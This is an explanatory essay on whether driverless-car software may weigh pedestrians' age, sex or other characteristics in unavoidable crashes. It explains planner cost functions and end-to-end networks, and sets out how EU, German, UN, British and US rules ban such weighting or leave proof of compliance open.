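# Rules on what an AI system may base its decisions on: driverless cars, pedestrian characteristics and proof of compliance

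## How a driverless car decides, and what a rule on its reasons would govern

A driverless car's software monitors the road, predicts what other road users will do, and chooses how to steer and brake. Lawmakers can regulate the software's results, such as by limiting how often it injures people. They can also regulate its reasons, by prohibiting decisions based on personal characteristics such as age, sex, race or disability. EU and German law already forbid driverless cars from weighting lives by such characteristics when a crash is unavoidable.

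Suppose a lorry sheds its load ahead of a driverless car, too close for the car to stop. An old man is standing on the traffic island to the left, a girl is waiting at the kerb to the right, and every path the car can still take puts one of them at risk. May the software take their ages into account, and if the manufacturer says it did not, how would anyone know?

What a rule on a driverless car's reasons would govern depends on how the software turns sensor readings into a manoeuvre. A pedestrian's age can affect that process at four points, only one of which is the deliberate ranking of lives that people usually have in mind. In the newest systems, an inspector may find no line of code for any of them.

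### From sensor readings to a manoeuvre

Engineers have traditionally described driving as a chain of stages. *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Fernández Llorca and Gómez, 2021), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes localisation, scene understanding, path planning, control and interaction with users. Localisation places the car on a map. Scene understanding, or perception, turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position and a speed, such as a parked van, a cyclist or a pedestrian two metres from the kerb.

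Behaviour prediction then forecasts where each of these road users will be over the next few seconds. This is difficult because people react to one another and to the car, so the software has to reason about them jointly, as Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*. The forecast is normally a range of possibilities. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) use a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path and a bell-shaped distribution around it.

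The planner compares possible manoeuvres and picks one. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, which is open-source research software from Munich, generates a set of candidate trajectories and gives each one a risk value for every road user. It sets aside any trajectory whose risk exceeds a fixed maximum, unless nothing better remains. It then gives each remaining trajectory a penalty score and selects the one with the lowest. The car follows that trajectory for a single time step before the procedure repeats. Control, the last stage, converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

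### What the planner adds up

Planners of this kind need a single number for how bad a manoeuvre is. Leaving aside comfort and progress towards the destination, the part of the cost that concerns people has this basic form:

C(m) = Σᵢ pᵢ(m) × hᵢ(m) × wᵢ

Here m is a candidate manoeuvre, such as braking hard while moving half a metre to the left, and the sum covers every person i the system has detected. The term pᵢ(m) is the probability that the manoeuvre ends in a collision involving that person, and hᵢ(m) is the expected injury if the collision happens, on a scale from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (the worst injury the model covers). Their product is the person's risk. The weight wᵢ sets how heavily harm to this person counts compared with the same harm to somebody else. If every weight is 1, the planner looks for the manoeuvre with the least total expected injury.

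The injury model, the formula behind h, starts from the change in speed that a road user undergoes in the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues calculate this by multiplying the speed at which the two parties approach each other (the closing speed) by the other party's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 95 per cent of the closing speed and the car's by 5 per cent. The model then converts the change in speed and the area of impact into a probability of serious injury, using an S-shaped curve that the researchers fitted to American crash records. It uses one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

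Their planner also, in effect, weights each road user's risk. It gives each person a responsibility factor between 0 and just under 1, and a higher factor makes that person's risk count for less in the total. A pedestrian who breaks a traffic rule can receive a higher factor, and so can the driver of a heavy vehicle, because of the danger the vehicle brings into traffic. The factor stays below 1 because a factor of 1 would remove the person's risk from the total. The planner also penalises unequal risks and the worst possible single injury, so the simple sum above is only part of what it minimises.

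### Four points of entry

The most obvious way for a personal characteristic to affect the decision is through the weight w. A programmer could set w higher for the girl than for the old man, arguing that she has more years to lose. That would plainly rank one life above another, and it is also the easiest use of a personal characteristic to describe in a statute.

Age can affect the decision through the injury model even without such a ranking. An eighty-year-old is more likely than a thirty-year-old to suffer a serious injury from the same impact, so a model that uses age will give the older person a higher h. Other things being equal, the planner will then steer towards the younger one. Geisslinger and colleagues leave age, sex and quality-of-life measures out of their injury model, citing the requirements of ethics committees and the law in many countries, but they keep mass. A system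 that estimated each pedestrian's mass separately would recover a little information about age, because children are light. Mass would then be a proxy, a permitted attribute that carries information about a forbidden one. The effect is slight in this formula, because a child of 25 kg takes 98 per cent of the closing speed and the adult 95 per cent.

The third route is predicted movement. A forecasting network trained on real traffic may well learn that children change direction suddenly and that old people cross slowly, and the collision probability p will then differ with age. This use of age is mostly protective. If the forecast for a running child covers a wider area, that is a reason for the car to slow down earlier.

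Finally, detection affects the decision because the planner's sum includes a term only for people the perception system has detected. If a detector misses small children more often than adults, or detects them half a second later, the planner treats a child's risk as zero while the child is undetected. This can happen even if no component estimates anyone's age and the weights are equal.

Because the terms are multiplied together, raising a person's expected injury by a tenth in every collision changes the cost exactly as much as raising the weight given to that person by a tenth. The car makes the same choice in both cases, so an observer at the roadside cannot tell an engineer's medical estimate from an engineer's view of whose life counts for more. In a modular system, which has separate stages with labelled quantities passing between them, an inspector can at least check the program.

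### Systems in which the quantities have no name

Many current systems offer that possibility only in part or not at all. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) contrasts modular designs, where engineers specify by hand what each stage passes to the next, with end-to-end designs, where jointly trained neural networks turn raw sensor data into the car's motion. The paper's model takes images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent movement. It produces a short written chain of reasoning and then a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. None of these is a collision probability, an injury estimate or a weight for a person.

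A network like this may still treat people differently by age. If the human drivers in its training data gave children a wider berth, a network that learns to imitate them would probably do the same. The influence of age would be somewhere in the network's representation, the unlabelled internal numbers that encode what it has detected. NVIDIA reports that an extra round of training to bring the written reasoning and the path into closer agreement improved their consistency by 37 per cent, which implies that the two can differ. Written reasoning that never mentions age is therefore weak evidence that age played no part.

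In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, explains that "end-to-end" describes a way of training. Error signals travel back through the whole system, which may still consist of distinct modules, but the information passed between those modules changes. In older software, a programmer decided what to record about a pedestrian. In newer software, training determines a string of numbers for each object, and the article suggests that for a pedestrian these might encode the position of the head, arms and legs. Such details of posture and proportion would carry a good deal of information about age, even if no one intended them to.

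Waymo's own cars appear to work roughly this way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model with two input components, a fast one that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and a slower one that interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectories. The design includes named objects and attributes, which help with checking, but the components also pass learned numbers between them. An inspector who confirmed only that no named attribute was "age" would not have examined those numbers.

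Waymo has moved steadily in this direction. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a shift from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models, in which data and not "brittle human priors" determine what is relevant. Waymo does not rely on a single network, and a separate layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, given its head start.

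Wayve, a London company, has gone further by replacing the old chain of components with one network, as its chief executive, Alex Kendall, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Kendall says engineers now have good tools for studying such networks, but calls it naive to expect to trace an outcome to a single line of code or a single cause. Shirouzu, in a Reuters report of July 2026, quotes Eiichi Akashi, technology chief at Wayve's customer Nissan, who considers the system the most advanced but finds it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". The system began carrying members of the public on supervised rides on Uber's network in London on 3 September (Wayve, 2026).

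NVIDIA, which supplies driving software to carmakers, says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA an end-to-end system does the core driving while a parallel classical system adds guardrails. The CLA has driver assistance rather than full autonomy. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV product page describes the classical system as a safety-certified perception and planning stack.

These are companies' accounts of their own products, and Understanding AI suspects that both camps exaggerate how much they differ. But the accounts agree that the common design in 2026 is a large, jointly trained network that proposes how to drive, often with a separate layer that can veto the proposal. This design is replacing the purely modular one described in textbooks. The veto layer does little to enforce a rule about reasons. Waymo's layer, as the company describes it, checks for collisions and for breaches of physical or legal limits.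 If two trajectories are both lawful and physically sound, but one passes closer to the old man and the other closer to the girl, the layer will allow both, whatever led the network to prefer one of them.

### Rules on features, outcomes and process

A feature rule governs which attributes a decision may be based on, whatever the result. An examination board applies one when it removes candidates' names before marking. The marks may be generous or harsh, but they must not depend on the candidate's name.

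An outcome rule, such as a crash test standard, requires a result but leaves open how to achieve it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) cites the American standard, which tests cars mainly at 35 miles per hour (56 km/h). Whether a car passes does not depend on its designers' reasoning.

A process rule governs how a firm does its work. For example, a rule may require a restaurant to log the temperature of its refrigerators every day, and the restaurant can comply fully and still serve spoiled food.

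For a driverless car, a feature rule might forbid the planner from using a pedestrian's age. An outcome rule might require equal detection rates for children and adults, and a process rule might require the manufacturer to document its training data. Complying with one of these rules does not guarantee complying with the others. A car whose software does not use age may still hit more children, because they are small and hard to see behind parked cars. If the manufacturer corrected this by making the car more cautious around anyone who looked young, it would improve the outcome but break a strict feature rule. Two cars might also follow identical paths through a city while only one complied with the feature rule, because the other used age to help choose its path.

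Stanovsky and colleagues argue that crash tests work because physics connects the test to other crashes, so a car that withstands an impact at 50 km/h will withstand slower ones too. Deep learning, they say, has no predefined features and no comparable theory, so good behaviour in tested scenes does not guarantee good behaviour in new ones. They conclude that without major technical breakthroughs regulators cannot test such systems as they test cars or drugs. That seems too strong for outcome rules, since a large and varied sample of scenes does support an estimate for similar scenes, even without a theory of the network. The argument is stronger against feature rules. An examination board that wants to hide a candidate's name knows where it is on the paper, but someone would first have to find out where a network that has formed its own features represents age, if it does so at all.

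### Forced choices and ordinary driving

Choices like the one between the old man and the girl are probably very rare. They arise only when the car can no longer stop, at least two people stand in different possible paths, and the car still has enough control to choose between those paths. Geisslinger and colleagues follow an expert group of the European Commission in treating such dilemmas as an extreme case of the risk management involved in all driving. They do not estimate how often these dilemmas occur, and a reliable estimate would be hard to get because crash records show where the car went but seldom what alternatives it still had. Even in their simulations of 2,000 traffic scenarios, some of them built to be dangerous, most risk values were so close to zero that the researchers compared only the hundred highest.

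Small shifts of risk, by contrast, happen all the time. A car that moves left to give a cyclist room comes closer to oncoming traffic. A car that merges into a narrow gap saves its passengers a wait but leaves the driver behind with less space to brake. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, measured this kind of trade-off in 683 simulated scenarios of turning, merging and motorway driving. They compared a planner that minimised only the risk to its own car with one that balanced the risk to everyone. With the second planner, the car's own risk rose by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent, while the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent.

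The figures cannot be converted into injuries prevented, because they are in the model's own units of expected collision severity and the simulated road users kept to fixed paths whatever the car did. Geisslinger and colleagues likewise found that, compared with a selfish planner, their planner moved risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car. In the few simulated accidents that occurred, however, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under both planners. The two studies show that the choice of cost function redistributes risk in everyday traffic, even when no one faces a dilemma.

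Neither study varied the age or sex of the people around the car. But the car would choose between the old man and the girl using the same sum that sets its distance from a pedestrian on an ordinary pavement, which it recomputes at every time step. If that sum gave slightly more weight to the young, the car would leave young people a few centimetres more room and others a few less over millions of miles, though no single pass would look wrong. A rule that applies only once a crash has become unavoidable would not cover these differences.

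## What current law forbids and what proof it asks for

The bans now in force in Germany and the EU are of this narrow kind. The German ban dates from 2021 and the European one from 2022, and both seem to go back to a rule that a German ethics commission wrote in 2017. Lawmakers stated in a few lines what a manufacturer must not do, but left largely open how it should prove compliance.

### From an ethics report to German law

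In 2016 Germany's transport minister set up a commission on the ethics of automated driving. Its members included lawyers and philosophers, and Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Rule 9 of the commission's 2017 report covers accidents that the car cannot avoid. It strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, including age, gender and physical or mental constitution.

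Rule 9 also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, for example by killing one person to save several. Yet the commission accepted that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. Its members did not agree on how to reconcile the two statements. In rule 8, they warned that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the particular situation, so nobody can program a car to make that choice in a way that is beyond ethical question.

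The German parliament turned only part of this into law. The Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since July 2021, added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. Under section 1e(2) no. 2, a car with an autonomous driving function needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- (a) Its purpose must be to avoid and reduce harm.
- (b) If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account and put human life first. The car should hit a parked van rather than a pedestrian.
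- (c) If every remaining option endangers a human life, it must not provide for any further weighting by personal characteristics.

Parliament thus replaced the commission's list of features with the general term "personal characteristics" and left out the prohibition on offsetting. An ordinary planner that adds up expected injuries with every weight set to 1 will usually endanger one person rather than three. The commission's text puts that design in doubt, but point (c) allows it because the number of people in the car's path is not a characteristic of any one of them.

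The June 2022 ordinance that implements the Act adds a rule for such dilemmas: a manufacturer may not put the occupants' protection ahead of other people's when the car can save the occupants only by endangering somebody else. People now call this the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first in a crash.

### How the clause reached EU law

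A manufacturer that wants to sell driverless cars across the EU needs type approval, an authority's certification that a type of vehicle meets the legal requirements. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the requirements for the driving system. It applies to fully automated vehicles used within a predefined area (such as robotaxis), on a fixed route between two hubs, or for automated valet parking. It does not apply to driver assistance that a human has to supervise.

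The ban is in point 2.1.1.1 of Annex II, which lists performance requirements. In a case of "unavoidable alternative risk to human life", the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The odd English of the first phrase shows that the clause came from the German Act, which uses the equally unusual *unvermeidbare alternative Gefährdung* (unavoidable alternative endangerment) of human life.

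The Commission added the ban on weighting fairly late. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), a working draft from July 2021 with comments from governments and industry in the margin, does not include it. In the draft's section on critical traffic situations, a single sentence requires the car to avoid a crash if it can do so safely without causing another. Germany objected that "safely" was not defined. Navya, a French maker of driverless shuttles, asked about a car that can avoid hitting a pedestrian only by risking a collision from behind, when the pedestrian would be hurt more badly. "How do you evaluate it?" the company wrote. The draft had no rule for trading one person's risk against another's.

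A second draft was in circulation by 24 November 2021, when DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for the digital industry, commented on it. A further draft was public by 13 April 2022, according to IGARR's *EU* (2022), a notice on vehicle safety rules. The final text, dated 5 August 2022, contains the ban, so the Commission must have inserted it within a period of about thirteen months.

The regulation's eight recitals, the opening paragraphs in which EU lawmakers give their reasons, don't mention the ban, so the best evidence of its origin is its wording. Two other changes to the draft also follow German law. The July draft had an example about giving all road users and occupants the highest priority, but the final text gives that priority to the protection of human life, as point (b) of the German provision does. The final text also adds its own Mercedes rule. The Commission probably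 adopted the German provisions as a set.

The ban has not changed since. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted on 3 March 2026, revised several definitions and two points of Annex III and added Annex V on automated valet parking, but left Annex II, which contains the ban, unchanged. Valet parking systems must satisfy both Annex II and Annex V, so the ban covers them too. The regulation defines 35 terms, including "fault" and "time to collision", but not "weighting" or "personal characteristics", and the amendment did not add them.

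### The provisions beside the ban

Point 2.1.1.2, the European Mercedes rule, forbids a manufacturer to put the protection of people inside the car above the protection of people outside it. The German version applies only when the car can save its occupants only by harming others. The European version has no such condition, although its place in the section on critical situations suggests that it concerns emergencies. Under the European rule, the planner's sum must give a pedestrian at least as much weight as a passenger. The rule allows a manufacturer to give passengers less weight than pedestrians.

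Under point 2.1.2, the strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision "should" take account of the vulnerability of the road users involved, which is weaker than the "shall" in the two preceding points. Elsewhere the regulation gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users, which suggests that vulnerability here means lacking the protection of a vehicle's body. If it also includes frailty from old age, the provision is hard to reconcile with the ban.

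These points belong to section 2 of Annex II, on critical traffic situations. Section 1, on normal traffic, requires the car to keep appropriate distances and to anticipate danger from pedestrians, including those it cannot fully see. That section has no rule against weighting, so a preference that affects only how much room a car leaves people in everyday traffic does not breach point 2.1.1.1. The manufacturer would be in breach only if the preference still influenced decisions once the car could no longer avoid endangering someone.

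### A signature in Germany

Section 1f(3) no. 4 of the Road Traffic Act obliges the manufacturer to give a binding declaration that the car meets the requirements of section 1e(2), which include the ban. The Federal Motor Transport Authority then decides whether to grant an operating permit.

A declaration of this kind has some value because it commits the company on the ban specifically, and the company cannot say later that nobody raised it. Someone there also has to consider the question before signing. But a declaration contains only the conclusion, and its value depends on what the signatory was able to check. Engineers can check the weights of a modular planner before they sign, but with an end-to-end network they could sign in good faith, having never programmed any preference, and still be wrong about what the network learned.

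Point (c) describes a property that the system must not have, but does not itself prescribe a test that would catch the error. It leaves the manufacturer and the Authority to work out how to detect it.

### An assessment without a method in the EU

The EU procedure looks more demanding. Article 3 requires the approval authority, or a testing organisation it designates, to assess every requirement of Annex II, including the ban, by the procedures in Annex III. Annex III sets out traffic scenarios, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests, conditions for relying on simulation, and duties to report once the cars are on the road.

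These procedures are meant to establish whether a car is safe. In its comments on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complained that the tests dealt mainly with how the car responds to other vehicles and were insufficient for pedestrians and cyclists in towns. However, even a good pedestrian test would not show whether a car complies with the ban if it used only one pedestrian. When a single dummy moves into the road, the assessor learns whether the car brakes in time, but the car does not have to choose between people.

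The paperwork has the same focus. The manufacturer submits an information document with the application, following a template in Annex I. Its headings include an outline of the software architecture, how the system's logic comes about, and a demonstration of compliance. An authority could use any of these to ask how the planner treats different people, but no heading requires it to. The validation part ends with the manufacturer's declaration that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users. Unlike the German declaration, it does not cover the ban.

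The European Commission defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a comparable vehicle with a human driver. Because the definition refers to overall risk, a manufacturer could sign the declaration truthfully and still have violated point 2.1.1.1. For example, a robotaxi might halve the risk to everyone on the road but always endanger the older person in the rare case where it must endanger one of two people. Its overall risk would still be far below the threshold.

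The official guidance does not close this gap. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a voluntary commentary from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives manufacturers and authorities acceptable ways of showing compliance. It runs to more than eighty pages, but its entry for section 2 of Annex II, which contains the ban, is one sentence stating that the document includes no guidance for it. The entries for the five other sections on driving behaviour, failures and communication with passengers are identical, so the editors did not single out the ban. Explanations begin only at section 7, on functional and operational safety.

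Ciuffo and colleagues discuss the regulation's example of an acceptable rate, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. That rate is useful for judging overall safety, but it also shows why accident records will not expose a breach of the ban. Except for valet parking, EU law still limits driverless cars to small series of at most 1,500 registrations per type a year. If 1,500 cars each drove for 5,000 hours a year, they would cover 7.5 million hours, and at the example rate they would be involved in about three deaths every four years. Most of those deaths would involve no choice between two people, so even decades of records would contain too few relevant cases to show that a car favoured the young.

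During the drafting, CITA, an international association of vehicle inspection bodies, asked how anyone could prove that a car obeys the traffic rules of each member state, and whether the manufacturer's own confirmation would be enough. A drafter replied in the margin of the July 2021 text that physical tests would show basic compliance and the manufacturer's validation would cover the rest, "OEM simulation mostly I guess". Traffic rules are at least published, and anyone watching can see a car run a red light. The ban was not yet in the draft, and nobody asked the same question about it.

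### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree common vehicle standards, approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because they fall under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States.

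Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, by the end of January 2027. If adopted, the regulation will take effect immediately, except in countries that have objected or have chosen not to apply it yet.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, quotes several provisions on collisions from the draft technical regulation. The system's driving must not cause a collision, and if one is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Both rules concern results, and none of the quoted provisions limits the grounds on which a car may choose between people. The selection is short, however, and the full draft may contain such a limit. "Shall aim" would also be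 hard to enforce. Germany objected to the same wording in another part of the EU's 2021 draft because an inspector cannot verify an aim.

For proof, the UN texts rely on a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Presenting the texts in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said they depend more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, includes the session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case could accommodate a feature rule quite well, since a manufacturer could add a claim, with evidence, that the planner does not use age. But its top-level claim concerns risk, and a manufacturer can support that claim without mentioning how the car chooses between people.

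Work on interpretation is further along here than in the EU. A guidance document of 13 November 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, covers a system's performance in both normal and critical situations, whereas the Joint Research Centre's commentary leaves both out. Governments have also begun to discuss end-to-end systems. In October 2026 Japan told the drafting group that it is hard to see how such systems reach decisions or to reproduce their behaviour, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the issues first, then considering whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the texts. The group is planning this phase for 2026 to 2028, so manufacturers will probably have deployed these systems for several years before any such requirement applies.

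The UN rules may also affect the European ban. The European Commission said its March 2026 amendment was partly meant to align EU rules with the UN framework. If the EU accepts approvals under Regulation 185 in place of its own, the ban will remain in force only if the UN text contains an equivalent or the Commission keeps point 2.1.1.1 as a separate requirement.

### Britain, China and the United States

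Britain is regulating self-driving cars by their behaviour and its results. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether a self-driving car may use the roads, and must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation the Department for Transport published in June, contains a draft of the statement with ten principles. The general standard is that of a careful and competent human driver. Principle 6 includes avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, and principle 7 covers showing consideration around people at particular risk, including children, older adults and disabled people.

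Principle 7 effectively encourages the use of age recognition, since a car that identifies a child at the kerb and slows down is doing what the principle describes. If the same car endangered an old man to spare a child, the draft would not make the reason for its choice unlawful in itself. The transport secretary would have to consider the outcome, specifically whether the car's way of driving had disproportionately raised the risk to older people as a group.

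This question would be hard to answer with figures. The Department for Transport decided against a numerical safety target partly because early deployments will be too small to yield statistically significant results. Comparing age groups would require even more data, because it divides the same few collisions into smaller sets. The department also considered a principle on explainability but left it out because it thought other parts of the regulatory framework were a better place for it. The draft principles therefore do not require a manufacturer to show why its car acted as it did.

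China is basing a national regulation on the UN draft. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the Chinese version would contain additional and more detailed provisions, according to the session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces.

The United States has no federal regulation specific to driverless cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves a vehicle type before it is sold. In January 2026 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, invited comments on the UN draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Members of the 1998 agreement should start a national procedure to adopt such a regulation in whole or in part, but they may give notice that they cannot. Sidley expects that the US will almost certainly not write the UN draft into its regulations.

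NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The list of possible chapters in GlobalAutoRegs includes safety cases, crashworthiness and behaviour after a crash, but nothing on how a car should choose whom to endanger. A binding ban would also have to meet the federal requirement, noted by Sidley, that American vehicle safety standards be specific and objective. In practice, these standards state a performance requirement and a test. The EU's point 2.1.1.1 would be unlikely to qualify as written, because it has no procedure for detecting a breach.

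## Whether to regulate features, outcomes or both

A legislature could regulate only outcomes that an inspector can count, such as injuries or pedestrians the car fails to detect. Nobody would then have to prove what a car bases its decisions on. This would be a mistake if some wrongs never appear in the counts, but sensible if bans on using age or sex achieve little in practice, as critics say of older bans in lending.

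### Wrongs that leave no trace in the figures

The basic argument for a feature rule is that people's lives are of equal worth. Suppose driverless cars kill four people a year in each of two cities. In the first city, the victims are whoever happened to be in the way. In the second, the software steers towards the older person whenever it has a choice. Old people in the second city have a complaint that those in the first do not, because a manufacturer has treated their lives as worth less.

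Under an outcome rule, a regulator could compare deaths across age groups, but only if there were enough deaths to compare. If a car forced to endanger one of two people always endangered the older, six cases in a row would look suspicious, since chance alone would produce such a run once in 64 times. A weaker bias is much harder to detect. An investigator would need about 200 such cases to have a good chance of distinguishing a car that endangers the older person 60 per cent of the time from one that does so half the time. A fleet of 1,500 cars with about three deaths every four years would take more than 250 years to produce that many cases, even if every death involved such a choice.

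Legislation may be justified even though these cases are rare, because a preference in software differs from a human driver's reflex. The manufacturer programs the preference, or lets training produce it, long before anyone is in danger, and every car of that type then has it.

Public trust also matters. Pedestrians have not agreed to share the road with driverless cars, and they may not tolerate a car that ranks them. It is not obvious, however, that they would object to a ranking by age.

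### What people say they want

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of the question. The researchers' website showed visitors a car that could not avoid a fatal crash and asked whether it should swerve or stay on course. The scenes varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

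Because several factors could change at once, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor changes people's choices, averaged over the others. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for elderly ones. Since visitors always had to spare one side, this means they chose the young about three times out of four. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were about as strong. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mainly Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in a cluster of mostly Latin American ones.

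Awad and colleagues point out that this conflicts with rule 9 of the German ethics commission. They warn of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but they don't conclude that governments should follow the majority. Their respondents chose to visit the website, so the percentages may not hold for whole populations.

Bigman and Gray (2020) raised a different objection in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, which was that the website made people choose between victims, so nobody could answer that age or sex should not matter. They surveyed about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain, giving one group the same forced choice and another group a third option, to treat both lives equally. In the forced choice between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved women, but 97.9 per cent of those offered equal treatment chose it. About 80 per cent chose equal treatment when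 the choice was between children and elderly people.

In a published reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team objected that they had worded the first two options in terms of whom the car would kill, but the third only in terms of treating lives equally. The team wrote that an equally accurate third option would be for the car to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had run a second survey with a more neutral third option, and support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. Support for treating the sexes equally remained high, at 92.6 per cent.

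The team also released unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The most common setting for sex, fitness and social status was equal treatment, although the same people had favoured high-status characters in the crash scenes. For age, most settings still favoured the young. However, each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's earlier preference, which probably kept some answers away from the midpoint.

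Both teams found that most people, given the option, want the car to ignore sex, fitness and status. Their findings on age differ, and the answer seems to depend on how the question is asked. Neither team asked about race or disability. Public trust is therefore a good argument for most of the European ban but an uncertain one for the part that covers age.

### Minimising harm and the objection from dignity

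A legal argument for a different priority starts from article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The article obliges states to take reasonable precautions against lethal dangers they know about, including road traffic. Software makes it possible to decide in advance how a car distributes unavoidable harm. If a legislature sets no rule, manufacturers will decide, and some people may die whom a rule would have saved. The state therefore has a reason to require cars to protect the larger group, even when this harms the smaller one. Nobody knows beforehand which group they will be in, so such a rule reduces everyone's risk.

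German lawyers mostly reject this. Article 1 of Germany's constitution makes human dignity inviolable, and in 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that killing the passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere objects. On this view, a state that orders a car to hit one person to save three treats that person the same way.

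The comparison with the airliner is weaker than it looks, because the passengers would have been killed deliberately and with certainty, whereas a planner compares probabilities of injury among people who all use the roads and all benefit from lower risk. Many European constitutions also lack a dignity clause as explicit as Germany's. Article 2 probably neither requires a car to protect the larger group nor forbids it from doing so, and the European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on the question.

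A ban on using personal characteristics still lets a car protect the larger group, so it conflicts with minimising harm only when harm is measured by more than the number of people harmed. Suppose a car must hit either an old man, who would have a 40 per cent chance of dying, or a girl, who would have a 20 per cent chance because she is less frail. A planner that minimises expected deaths will use age to estimate these risks and steer towards the girl. If the man has 10 years left to live and the girl has 70, the expected loss is 4 years for him and 14 for her, so a planner that minimises lost years, which also depend on age, will steer towards him.

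The argument from everyone's advance interest also works better for some characteristics than for others. People who live a full life might accept a rule that favours the young, because they would gain from it early and lose from it later. But a rule that favoured men would disadvantage a woman all her life, and a rule that favoured the able-bodied would do the same to someone disabled from birth. Age is therefore the hardest characteristic to justify including in a feature rule, and sex, race and disability are much easier.

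### What happened to older bans

Insurers used to set prices by sex because sex predicts claims. Women live longer on average, so an annuity, which pays an income until death, costs more to provide for a woman. Young men have more serious car accidents than young women. An EU directive of 2004 required equal premiums for men and women but let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In March 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats, the EU Court of Justice struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012. The court held that an exception with no time limit contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment, so the ruling did not depend on whether the statistics were right.

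The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling let insurers keep using factors correlated with sex. An insurer could still charge more for a powerful engine, although more men than women drive such cars, as long as engine size was a risk factor in its own right. In Britain, young women's car premiums rose towards young men's, but men as a whole still paid more on average, apparently because their cars, mileage, jobs and claims records differed from women's. The ban gave a man and a woman with the same car, job and record the same quote, which is what a feature rule can do, but it did not require insurers to make average premiums equal.

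American lending law has traditionally combined a rule on features with a check on outcomes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, marital status or age, among other things. Gillis (2022) notes in *The Input Fallacy* that this holds even where the characteristic helps to predict default. As an exception, a statistically sound scoring system may use age, provided that being 62 or over does not count against an applicant. A rule for driverless cars could similarly let software use a pedestrian's age to protect that pedestrian but not to disadvantage them.

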